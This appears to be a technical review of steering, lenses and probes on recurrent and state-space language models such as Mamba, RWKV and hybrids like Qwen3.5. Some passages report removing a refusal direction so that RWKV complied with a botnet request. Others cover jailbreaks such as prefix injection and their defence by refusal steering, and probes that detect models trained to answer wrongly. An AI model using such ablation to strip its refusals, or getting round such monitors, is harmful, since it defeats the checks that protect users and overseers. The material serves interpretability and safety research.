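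Paulo and colleagues also biased their results by choosing the layer separately for each multiplier. They reported the layer with the highest probability of the behaviour for positive multipliers, and the layer with the lowest for negative ones. If steering did nothing and the probability just varied by 0.05 in either direction from layer to layer, this procedure would still show a rise of 0.05 for positive multipliers and a fall of 0.05 for negative ones. Extreme values are more likely in models with more layers, such as the 64-layer Mamba. The bias can't account for all of the results, since the effects in RWKV were consistent across layers, but it matters for effects as small as those on sycophancy. Applying the same selection to a random direction would have shown how much of each effect to discount.

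In these experiments, the steering recipe worked on both recurrent architectures without changes. Lenses and probes from the same study also worked.

### Removing a direction from RWKV

A related method, directional ablation, removes an activation's component along r instead of adding to it. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) found that removing the refusal direction made the same chat-tuned RWKV model output strings of numbers and symbols.

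They trace this to the assumption that zero means "no refusal". Suppose the component along r averages 50 on harmless prompts and 54 on harmful ones. Ablation sets it to 0, far outside the range that the later layers normally receive. Their correction moves the component to the harmless average first:

h′ = h − proj_r(h) + proj_r(h⁻) + αr

Here proj_r gives the part of a vector that lies along r, and h⁻ is the average activation on harmless prompts. In the example, α = 0 sets the component to 50 and α = 1 sets it to 54. With the correction and α = 0, RWKV wrote coherent text and complied with a request to help build a botnet.

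The published evidence for RWKV is a single sample output, and Marshall and colleagues tested only one recurrent model. Their explanation does not depend on recurrence, because any model whose activations lie far from zero along r would have the same problem. The failure is therefore a reason to check where a new model's activations lie along r before ablating anything.

### Steering the recurrent state

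Paulo and colleagues also applied the recipe to the recurrent state s_l of each layer:

v_l = E[s_l | z] − E[s_l | not z]

In RWKV-v5 the state is a set of matrices, so v_l is too, but the subtraction works the same way.

State steering changed the multiple-choice answers of both Mamba and RWKV. Paulo and colleagues also used it to control what RWKV wrote. They computed a state vector from a single pair of instructions, "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it to the state at the last token before the reply. When asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. A vector from "Write about hate" and "Write about love" produced a story about sullen, unwelcoming dogs.

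These vectors went in only once, whereas residual-stream steering adds its vector at every generated token. One addition can be enough because each new state is computed from the previous one. If the inputs and gates stay the same, a change v in the state becomes, after n more tokens,

A_n A_(n−1) … A_1 v

The change is (1 − g)ⁿ v in the one-number state from the first section, with a gate of g at every token. The table gives the size of the change as a fraction of v. The last column gives the change for a vector of the same size as v added to the layer's input at every token, as in residual-stream steering.

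| Tokens later | Added once to the state, g = 0.01 | Added once to the state, g = 0.1 | Added to every input, g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With a gate of 0.01, over a third of the change remains after 100 tokens, but with a gate of 0.1, almost none remains after 50.

Both of the table's gates are realistic for Mamba. According to *Sessa* (2026), each state entry in Mamba shrinks at every token by a factor of exp(−λΔ_t), where λ is fixed for that entry and the step size Δ_t depends on the input. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports typical step sizes of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 in the smallest Mamba. With λ = 1, these give factors of 0.99 and 0.90, close to the table's. At the same λ, a single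 strongly written token with a step size of 1 would cut what remains of a state vector's effect to 37%. Entries with a larger λ lose the change faster.

The French story is weaker evidence of persistence than it looks. Once the first few words are in French, the model reads its own French text at every later step and would probably continue in French even if the vector had disappeared. A direct test of persistence would run the model on the same fixed reply with and without the vector and compare its predictions 10, 50 and 100 tokens in.

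If fading is a problem, the vector can be added again. *State-offset Tuning* (2025), a method for fine-tuning state-space models, learns a constant and adds it to the state at every token, just before the layer computes its output from the state. The constant never enters the recurrence, so it neither fades nor accumulates.

Newer recurrent layers forget more selectively. In layers that use the delta rule, each token has a key, which is the direction in which it writes to the state. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) shows that only the part of the old state along the current key is multiplied by 1 − β, while the rest persists. For example, if steering adds (1, 1) to the state and the next token has key (1, 0) and β = 0.5, the added change becomes (0.5, 1). A change in a direction that later tokens rarely use as a key could therefore last a long time. Gated DeltaNet,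 the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, combines the delta rule with general decay. *SANE* (2026) describes how RWKV-7 also combines the two, with a separate decay rate for each entry. There seem to be no steering tests on RWKV-7 yet.

### Why the two effects don't add up

Steering the residual stream and the state together changed the answers slightly more than either did alone, but less than the sum of the separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, adding the second vector slightly reduced the response. Paulo and colleagues suggest that residual-stream steering already changes the state, so adding the state vector has less further effect.

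The last column of the table supports the first half of this explanation, since a vector added to every input does build up in the state. But the two changes simply add together there. With a gate of 0.1, after 10 tokens, the state vector contributes 0.35 of v and the inputs contribute 0.65, which sum to exactly v. For the combined effect on the answers to fall short, something after the state, such as normalisation in later layers, must produce diminishing returns.

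The choice of layers could also produce a shortfall. Suppose residual-stream steering changes a probability by 0.10 at layer 20 and 0.05 at layer 30, while state steering changes it by 0.05 and 0.10 at the same layers. The best separate effects sum to 0.20, but the best combined effect at one layer is 0.15, even though the effects add up within each layer. If Paulo and colleagues chose the best layer for each kind of steering here too, part of the shortfall may come from that choice.

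### Activation bottlenecks

Mohan and colleagues developed a method specifically for state-space models. It multiplies activations instead of adding a direction, and it aims to improve a model's general performance instead of changing a particular behaviour. For Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers and a width of 768, it works as follows:

1. Split each layer's weights into components that are each used on few inputs, and measure the entropy of their use, meaning how widely it is spread. The entropy peaks at layer 20, at 1.19 compared with 1.04 for layers 0 to 18 and 0.92 for layer 21. Mohan and colleagues interpret this peak as a bottleneck.
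2. Within layer 20, find the activations that vary most across inputs. They call these "delta-sensitive subspaces", after the step size Δ, though each seems to be a single entry of the 768-entry vector. This step keeps 668 of the 768.
3. Set each one to zero in turn and measure next-token accuracy on the Pile, a large collection of text.
4. Multiply by 5 the 435 entries whose removal lowered accuracy by more than 2%, and by 2 the 155 whose removal changed it by less than that. Leave the others alone.

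The factors of 5 and 2 come from a search over values between 0.1 and 100. The same settings apply to every benchmark.

The paper's ICML 2026 abstract reports an average improvement of 8.27% across five state-space models and six benchmarks. The full version gives the same average for seven models. Its list of models includes the steered Mamba itself and Mamba-2, which did not improve on the question-answering benchmark TriviaQA. The gains shrink in larger models. On RULER, a long-context benchmark that Mohan and colleagues ran at 1,000 tokens, the average score rose from 72.6 to 78.3 for Mamba-130M but only from 85.1 to 86.8 for Mamba-2.8B.

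Several of the figures that Mohan and colleagues report conflict. For Mamba, they give an average improvement of 23.32% and a largest improvement of 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, but an average can't exceed the largest value unless the units differ. The test that compares layers should support their choice of layer, but it shows no gain on IFEval. Steering layer 20 gives 72.5%, the same score as without steering, and steering any other layer they tried lowers it.

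The removal tests are even harder to reconcile with the method. Setting all the delta-sensitive activations in layer 20 to zero raised accuracy on the Pile from 63.5% to 78.0%, whereas multiplying the selected ones by 5 raised it by 1.5%. Mohan and colleagues argue that both interventions relieve an overloaded layer, but it is unclear why anyone should amplify the activations if removing them helps so much more. Looking for a bottleneck may still be sound, but the 8.27% result needs independent replication.

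The same study compares circuits (groups of activations that work together on a task) in Mamba and a transformer. It reports an activation similarity of 0.78, a functional similarity of 0.23 and an overall "architectural equivalence" score of 0.57, and finds that only 5% of features are transferable. Mohan and colleagues conclude that features that look alike often encode different information. That would fit the failures of mapped activations in the previous section, but the study doesn't include formulas for the scores, so it is hard to know what a functional similarity of 0.23 means.

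### Refusal in Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) provide the most direct comparison of steering across layer types. They computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, again as a difference of averages. When a linear probe detected harm in a prompt, they added the direction throughout the reply. They tested this against prefix injection, a jailbreak that tries to make the model begin its answer as if it had already agreed. Zamba2 is a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers.

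| Model | Output steered | Prompts | Successful attacks before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mamba block | 200 | 98.0 | 5.0 |
| RWKV-6 7B | Time-mix (recurrent) block | 40 | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| Zamba2-7B | Mamba-2 layers | 100 | 31.7 | 5.0 |
| Zamba2-7B | Attention layers | 100 | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Attention layers | 100 | 98.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention layers | 100 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

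Steering affected Falcon-Mamba at least as strongly as the transformers, which is good evidence that a purely state-space model can be steered. It also reduced the success rates of two other jailbreaks, role-play from 81.5% to 30.0% and fictional framing from 87.0% to 16.5%. The RWKV-6 result is much weaker, since successful attacks fell from 19 to 11. In a further test on RWKV-6, steering left 17.5% of attacks successful, while a random direction of the same size left 82.5%. The direction clearly matters there, but so does the model's sensitivity to any disturbance.

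The probe makes the steering selective. Without it, steering along the same direction made Falcon-Mamba refuse 86% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 12% normally. Returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired worked just as well as steering, so steering is not a better defence, but the experiment is useful evidence about how refusal works in these models.

The main practical finding concerns where to compute the direction. Bosco and Srinivasan took it from a block's output before the model adds that output to the residual stream. They then compared three combinations at the same absolute strength:

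| Direction computed from | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba, successful attacks (%) | Mistral, successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block output | Block output | 6 | 15 |
| Block output | Residual stream | 6 | 23 |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100 | 48 |

The results depended heavily on where the direction was computed and little on where it was added. The 100% compliance rate is misleading because steering with the residual-stream direction mostly produced repetitive nonsense, which the judge model classified as compliance. The residual-stream direction could also work at lower strengths, but only within a narrow range.

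Paulo and colleagues computed their vectors from the residual stream, which could be one reason their results were modest. But it wouldn't explain a difference between recurrent models and transformers, because Mistral shows the same pattern.

Bosco and Srinivasan found that a probe could detect harm from Mamba's step size Δ almost as well as from the block's output, but holding Δ constant left refusals unchanged. A recurrent model's gates can therefore carry readable information about a behaviour without controlling it.

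### Steering the layers of a hybrid

Most steering of current hybrids still uses the residual stream. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds mean-difference vectors to three Qwen3.5 models, computed by subtracting a base model's activations from those of a fine-tuned copy. Counting from zero, the steered layers are 11 to 13 in the 4B model, 11 and 12 in the 9B, and 22 to 25 in the 27B. Every fourth layer in Qwen3.5 is an attention layer, starting with layer 3, so each range includes one attention layer and one to three recurrent layers. This design can't separate the effects of the two layer types. The distinction may not matter much for residual-stream steering, because a vector added after any layer reaches all later layers of both kinds.

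Two studies intervened on the recurrent parts alone. Both swapped in activations or states from another prompt instead of adding a steering vector. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight word pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. At the prompt's final token, they replaced the output of recurrent layers 16 to 18 with the output from a prompt that asked about a different key. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. Replacing the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect. Swapping the recurrent state of layers 16 to 18 also redirected the answer. The next layer, attention layer 19, retrieves the value, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that layers 16 to 18 determine what layer 19 looks up. In Granite-4.0-1B, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, removing the output of the corresponding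 recurrent layers reduced accuracy to zero.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) combined stored information from two contexts in Qwen3.5-4B and in Falcon-H1-3B, which runs Mamba and attention side by side in each block. Each context contained a small dictionary and an instruction to answer only in a certain language. The model then answered a question using the vectors that attention had stored from the first context and the recurrent state from the second. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the dictionary value from the first context in the language of the second.

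When Afendulev and colleagues kept only the stored attention vectors from an instruction to answer in French, the models could name French as the requested language but still answered in English. With only the recurrent state, the models followed language instructions 70% to 80% as often as usual but could not retrieve any dictionary values. Persona instructions also worked three to five times better through the state than through the attention vectors.

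This pattern fits Paulo and colleagues' stories, in which a state vector changed RWKV's language and tone. It suggests that steering a hybrid's recurrent state would work well for changing how the model answers, but poorly for changing which facts it recalls from its context. The swaps don't prove that a steering vector would work there, because they replaced the entire state with one from a real context, whereas a steering vector must produce the change with a single averaged direction.

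## Lenses and probes on recurrent and state-space models

Unlike steering, lenses and probes read a model's activations without changing them. Paulo and colleagues tested both tools on recurrent models, using lightly modified versions of the transformer code, in the same study as their steering experiments.

### Why the lenses don't need attention

Each layer of a residual model adds its output F_l to the stream:

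h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

The model's final scores therefore depend on the activation at layer l plus everything that layer l and the later layers add to it. With W_U as the unembedding matrix,

scores = Norm[h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + …] W_U

The logit lens leaves out the added terms, and the tuned lens puts an affine map in their place:

LogitLens(h_l) = Norm[h_l] W_U

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(h_l A_l + b_l)

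The constant b_l accounts for what the remaining layers add on average. Suppose the first entry of the final activation is the score for "cat", the second is the score for "dog", and normalisation has no effect. If the activation at layer l is (3, 1) and the remaining layers usually add (0, 4), the model will usually predict "dog". The logit lens shows "cat", while a tuned lens with b_l = (0, 4) shows "dog". The same information can also lie along different directions at different layers, and the matrix A_l corrects for this.

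In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) chose the lens's parameters, A_l and b_l, to minimise the KL divergence between its prediction and the model's final one. KL divergence measures, in bits, how far one set of probabilities is from another. The lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the true next token, so it isn't rewarded for finding information that the model ignores.

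None of these formulas involves attention, so F_l can also be a Mamba block or an RWKV layer. The lenses do require each layer to add to the stream and to normalise only its own input, inside F_l. Mamba, RWKV and nearly all recent transformers normalise this way. The original transformer instead normalised the sum, h_(l+1) = Norm[h_l + F_l(h_l)], which rescales the whole stream at every layer. Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether the lenses suit that older design.

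### Lens results for Mamba, RWKV and Pythia

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for the 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4, and compared them with lenses for Pythia. All the models were trained on the Pile, so differences in training text can't explain differences between the lenses. Mamba and Pythia also share a tokenizer, which makes their perplexities per token directly comparable.

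The tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers. The steady fall wasn't guaranteed, because a recurrent model could have done most of its prediction in the last few layers, and the lens's perplexity would then have fallen little before them.

Mamba differed from the other models in its early layers. Its logit lens had much higher perplexity there than RWKV's, although the two were similar in later layers. The tuned lens only partly fixed this, and Mamba's tuned lenses were still worse than the other models' at the same relative depth, whatever the model's size. In the smallest Mamba, the early layers' lenses mostly returned the token the model had just read, and only later layers gave plausible next tokens.

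### Tied embeddings

Paulo and colleagues suspect the cause is Mamba's tied embeddings, which give each token the same vector at the model's input and output. RWKV-v4 and Pythia use separate vectors.

Before the first layer, the activation is the input vector of the current token. In a tied model, the logit lens takes the dot product of that vector with every token's input vector, and the current token usually scores highest. If "New" is (3, 1) and "York" is (1, 3), "New" scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 with itself and 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 with "York", so the lens returns "New". The scores are also symmetric, so "York" after "New" gets the same 6 as "New" after "York", although only "New York" is common in English. A model with separate output vectors can give "York" the output vector (3, 1) and so predict it directly from the input.

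This accounts well for the logit lens but less well for the tuned lens, whose matrix A_l could in principle turn "New" towards "York". Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that tying harms the tuned lens too. They compared tied and untied versions of the transformer OLMo-1B. At the input, the tuned lens's prediction was about 9.2 bits from the final prediction in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The gap narrowed over the following layers. They found the same pattern in two other pairs, including GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied), both trained on the Pile.

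The proposed explanation is that training shapes a tied matrix mainly for its output role. In the first 1,000 steps of training a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient reaching the matrix came from the output side. After a linear alignment, the finished matrix also resembled the untied model's output matrix (average cosine similarity 0.72) more than its input matrix (0.53). The first layers therefore receive vectors suited mainly to output.

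A transformer can therefore have the same early-layer problem, which supports Paulo and colleagues' hypothesis. RWKV-v4 also supports it, because it is recurrent and untied and its early layers did better. The evidence is still indirect, because Lopardo and colleagues compared single training runs and the two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset. Training the same Mamba model with and without tied embeddings would be a direct test.

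Tying the input and output embeddings doesn't always make the logit lens fail. The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, a tied transformer. But Belrose and colleagues found that in the transformers BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Researchers who see this in a recurrent model should check how the model handles embeddings before attributing the result to recurrence.

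### Probes on models that answer wrongly

Probes would be especially valuable if they could recover the correct answer from a model that gives a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues tested this with "quirky" models, repeating an earlier experiment on transformers. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Mamba 2.8b and eleven of the transformer BTLM 3b, each on a different two-choice task, such as arithmetic, science questions or authorship. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob".

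The researchers then trained linear probes on the residual stream, using only easy questions with "Alice", and tested whether the probes could identify the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob". This imitates the case where people can check a model's answers only when the questions are easy and the model is being truthful. The table gives the average AUC over the eleven tasks and the results for anomaly detection, which is explained below.

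| Type of probe | Correct answers, Mamba | Correct answers, BTLM | Anomaly detection, Mamba | Anomaly detection, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| CCS (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
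| CRC (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Two of these figures come from the paper's appendix because the main table conflicts with the appendix. The main table lists an AUC of 0.52 for BTLM with logistic regression on contrast pairs, a method that compares the activations for two opposite answers to the same question. That is the result for the last of the eleven tasks, and the average is 0.71. For anomaly detection with linear discriminant analysis, the main table lists 0.82 for Mamba, but the eleven results average 0.79.

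The probes found information that the models' answers did not reflect. On hard authorship questions with "Bob", the logistic regression probe had an AUC of 0.79, while Mamba's output had an AUC of 0.21, meaning it usually ranked the wrong answer above the right one. But on modular addition and squaring, every probe performed close to chance in both models.

Mamba's average lead over BTLM depends heavily on individual tasks. With difference in means, most of the lead comes from the science questions, where Mamba scored 0.91 and BTLM 0.67. Without that task, the two models' averages would be within 0.01 of each other. With logistic regression, nearly half of the lead comes from multiplication. The comparison also included only one base model of each architecture, so the results support the claim that probes work about as well on Mamba as on a similar transformer, but not that they work better.

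Anomaly detection has a different purpose. Instead of recovering the correct answer, it warns that the model is processing a question in an unusual way. Paulo and colleagues did this as follows:

1. For each question, collect the probe's output at every layer into one list x.
2. Compute the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these lists over easy "Alice" questions.
3. Score a new question by its Mahalanobis distance from that average, d(x) = √((x − μ) Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)ᵀ).
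4. Measure how well the distance separates hard "Bob" questions from hard "Alice" questions.

The distance accounts for how the layers normally vary together. If two neighbouring layers nearly always give similar outputs, a question that scores 2 at one and −2 at the other is far from normal, even if each value is ordinary by itself.

BTLM did better here with every type of probe, by 0.02 to 0.06, though one task again had a large influence. With logistic regression, BTLM separated the two names perfectly on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while Mamba scored 0.60. This difference accounts for about three-quarters of the average gap. Mamba can do better on probe transfer and worse on anomaly detection because a probe transfers well if the model represents the correct answer in the same way under both names, but an anomaly detector works only if something changes between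 them.

### Whether a readable layer is where the computation happens

A good probe score shows that a layer contains some information, not that the model uses it or computed it there. A common follow-up is to remove the probe's direction w (scaled to length 1) from the activations and see whether the model still does its task:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that the size of a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the model needs the information, although researchers often treat a large fall as evidence that it does and a small fall as evidence that it doesn't.

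The study uses artificial tasks in which the model has to keep track of something as it reads. In Parity, it reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In Dyck, it reports how many brackets are open, so the correct answers for "([])" are 1, 2, 1 and 0. In S3, it combines a series of permutations of three objects. Jiang trained small four-layer models from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained ones, including Mamba-130M (24 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers).

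After Mamba was fine-tuned, linear probes on its final layer were 97.9% accurate on Parity and 99.0% on Dyck. When the probe's direction was removed from that layer, the model lost only 0.02% of its above-chance accuracy on Parity and 0.67% on Dyck. The usual interpretation of such a result is that Mamba represents the answer in its final layer but doesn't use it.

Activation patching gave a very different impression. Jiang ran Mamba on pairs of sequences with different correct answers at a middle position. In the run on the second sequence, the activation at that position in the second-to-last layer was replaced with the one from the first sequence. Recovery was then measured as

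r = (patched − second) / (first − second)

where each term is the score that the model gives the first sequence's correct answer. The patch recovered 97.5% of the difference on Parity and 98.4% on Dyck, although the activations at all other positions still came from the second sequence.

These results are compatible because the activation contains the answer more than once. Jiang's simplest example is an activation (y, y), which holds the answer y in both entries. A probe may use only the first entry, and removing that direction leaves (0, y). The model's accuracy then collapses if the later layers use the first entry, but is unchanged if they use the second. Either way, the answer remains in the second entry, where a new probe can find it, whereas patching replaces both entries at once.

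Training a new probe after the removal tests whether the information is still there. In the small Mamba's final layer on Parity, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after it. Across the small models, probe accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of 60 runs. A further problem in pretrained Mamba on Parity was that the probe's direction carried no more of the activations' variance than a random direction. Removing it hardly changed the activations, so the 0.02% is not evidence either way about whether the model used the information.

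A stronger test is to remove a direction, train a new probe, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance or the number of removed directions reaches a limit (256 for the pretrained models). Jiang did this at the earliest layer where the probe was within half a percentage point of its best accuracy. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each model lost.

| Model and task | Removing the probes' directions | Removing as many random directions |
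|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M, Parity | 89% | 1% |
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 71% | 2% |
| Mamba-130M, Dyck | 71% | 10% |
| Pythia-160M, Dyck | 92% | 42% |

Losing 89% of its above-chance accuracy on Parity would take a model from 99% accuracy to about 55%, where guessing gives 50%. So Mamba did depend on the information that had looked irrelevant in the single-direction test. The probes reached chance in only 4 of the 16 runs, so the removal was usually incomplete, and a complete removal might have lowered accuracy further. The Dyck results are harder to interpret because 256 directions are a third of the stream's width, and removing that many at random already harms performance.

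But this test doesn't locate the computation either. For Mamba, the chosen layers were among the last two on Parity and the last four on Dyck. Hardly any later layers remain to recompute the answer, so removing the answer there is almost certain to hurt performance. The patching result has the same limitation, because it shows that the second-to-last layer contains nearly all the information that determines the output, but not where in the model that information came from.

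A probe can succeed at a late layer because an earlier layer computed the answer and left it in the residual stream, where it stays readable unless another layer overwrites it. The probe may also do part of the computation itself. For example, the number of unclosed brackets is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can calculate it from a layer that contains the two counts but not their difference.

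Jiang's layer-by-layer results on Dyck confirm that the most readable layer isn't the most sensitive one. In Mamba, the probe was most accurate at the final layer, but removing one direction did the most harm four layers earlier, where it eliminated 46% of the above-chance accuracy. Pythia had the same gap, with the greatest harm also four layers before the end. Because a single direction doesn't contain all of the information, these losses indicate how fragile each layer is but don't identify where the model counts brackets.

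How a probe's results change across layers depends on the task as well as the architecture. In the small models, Mamba's answer on Parity became fully readable only at the last layer, while its answer on Dyck was almost fully readable by the second layer. The transformer's answer on Dyck was readable from the first layer.

This kind of experiment can go wrong in a way specific to Mamba, because the standard software returns a block's output separately from the residual stream, which doesn't yet include that output. A researcher might train a probe on one and intervene on the other, even though they differ by more than 90% of the activation's size at either end of the model. This error had previously made every layer of pretrained Mamba seem insensitive to removing a direction.

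### Lenses on the recurrent state

All of these lenses and probes read the residual stream. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) builds lenses for the recurrent state as well, using the Jacobian lens, which earlier work had developed on transformers. This method measures how much a small change in each entry of an activation h changes each entry of the final layer's activation, at the same token and later ones, and averages the results over 1,000 texts. The averages form a matrix J_h, and the lens is LogitLens(h J_h). Unlike a tuned lens, it is not trained to match the model's predictions.

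The same calculation, applied to the state s flattened into a vector, gives a second matrix J_s. Both h J_h and s J_s are vectors in the final layer's coordinates, so researchers can decode them separately or add them together.

Wang and Reid tested whether the lenses could find a concept that a model needs to complete a prompt but that appears in neither the prompt nor the completion. For example, to complete "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", a model might first identify Seattle. The score depends on the best rank that a lens gives each concept at any layer. It is 1 if every concept ranks first at some layer and 0 if none reaches the top 100. A concept whose best rank is 10 contributes about 0.5. The table shows the results for Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, with 2.7 billion parameters.

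| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens, stream | Jacobian lens, state | Stream and state combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Several languages | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Order of operations | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Poetry | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Association | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
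| Typing errors | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The state lens beat every lens on the residual stream in all six tasks. When Wang and Reid shuffled the order of the state's entries before applying the lens, its scores fell to between 0.02 and 0.16, so the state's larger size alone doesn't explain the advantage. Adding the state also helped on at least five of the six tasks in Mamba-1 and in both versions of Mamba-3 they tested.

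The tuned lens did little better than the logit lens here, despite its clear advantage in Paulo and colleagues' tests. This is probably because the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the next-token prediction, and that objective does not reward showing "Seattle" when the next token will be "Canada".

A concept can also stay readable in the state after it disappears from the stream. In the Space Needle example, one layer's state lens ranked Seattle first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. Over the words "its northern border", the stream lens didn't place Seattle in the top 100 at any layer. But concepts aren't always readable in the state. For a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, the model answered correctly and "May" appeared in the stream near the end of the prompt, but it never reached the top 100 in the state.

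On lists of 80 words, an average of 7.5 earlier words appeared among the state lenses' top five predictions in at least one layer of Mamba-1, compared with 6.7 for Mamba-2. The stream lens for Pythia-2.8B found 2.1. A transformer can also keep earlier words in its stored attention vectors, which the stream lens doesn't decode, so the lower number doesn't mean that Pythia retains less.

As with probes, an accurate reading from a lens doesn't show that the model uses that information. In Mamba-2, Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the state lens's directions at each layer and token, and the model still gave all 37 of its originally correct answers. Jiang's objection applies here, since the state may contain the same concepts along other directions. Adding directions had more effect. When they shifted the state from one answer towards another, such as from Canada to Brazil, the new answer entered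 the model's top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials. Random changes of the same size never did this. But when a question required the model to reason from the new concept, the same kind of edit produced the right answer in only 2 of 90 trials, compared with 1 of 90 without any edit.

Researchers could also train probes directly on the recurrent state, but its size makes this harder. In the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B, each recurrent layer's state has about 524,000 entries (Young, 2026, *S0 Tuning*), while the residual stream has only a few thousand. A probe on the state therefore has many more ways to fit its training data by chance.

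### Reading a hybrid

A hybrid model holds information in the residual stream, in the recurrent state and in the vectors that its attention layers store for earlier tokens. Wang and Reid applied their lenses to Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention. The Jacobian lens on its residual stream beat the logit lens on only one of the six tasks, compared with all six on Pythia. Adding the recurrent state improved the result on four. Wang and Reid didn't read the stored attention vectors, so some of the concepts that the lenses missed may have been there. Nemotron also differs from the other models in size and training, so attention may not be the reason for the weaker results.

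Reading only one of these stores could mislead someone monitoring a hybrid. Afendulev and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether "sleep" had been in it. The models correctly answered no when they had only the stored attention vectors from the list, but often answered yes when they had only the recurrent state. With the recurrent state alone, they also made this mistake for "sunlight" after a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight", but rarely when only one half of the word had appeared. The state seems to preserve the topic of the list and parts of its words without recording exactly which words occurred.

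A probe on the state might therefore detect that a conversation is about sleep but be unreliable for checking whether a particular word came up. The attention vectors can hold an instruction to answer in French while the model answers in English, so a probe on them could detect an instruction that the model isn't following. Afendulev and colleagues measured how the state and the attention vectors each affect the model's answers, but left training probes on their contents to future work.

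## Whether transformers and recurrent models share features and circuits

Steering, lenses and probes all work to some degree when researchers rebuild them on recurrent models, but this doesn't show that recurrent models and transformers have the same internals. Taking the difference between average activations, for example, finds a direction for a behaviour in any model that represents the behaviour linearly, however that representation arises. Several studies have compared the models' internals directly. Some match features between dictionaries or fit maps between activations. Others trace circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together, to see whether a recurrent model solves the task in the same steps as a transformer.

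### Matching features between Mamba and Pythia

Wang and colleagues compared SAE features from Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M and found matching features at proportional depths. The correlation between a Pythia feature and its best-matching Mamba feature averaged 0.681.

This average is hard to interpret by itself. Each feature had about 590,000 candidates (24 Mamba layers with 24,576 features each), and the best of so many correlations will be above zero even if no features match. But two SAEs trained on the same activations learn somewhat different dictionaries, so even identical models would score below 1. Wang and colleagues ran three more comparisons to measure how much these effects matter.

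| Pythia's features compared with | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs for the same Pythia model | SAE training | 0.806 |
| SAEs for a Pythia model with another random seed | SAE training and model training | 0.725 |
| SAEs for Mamba | SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.681 |
| Random features, equally sparse | Everything | Below 0.196 |

Retraining the SAEs lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining Pythia from another seed lowers it by a further 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by another 0.044, so by this measure changing the architecture matters less than changing the seed.

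The 0.044 is a rough estimate. Mamba also differs from Pythia in depth and has tied embeddings, so the recurrence may not cause all of the drop. However, Mamba has twice as many layers to search as the second Pythia model, which may slightly raise its score.

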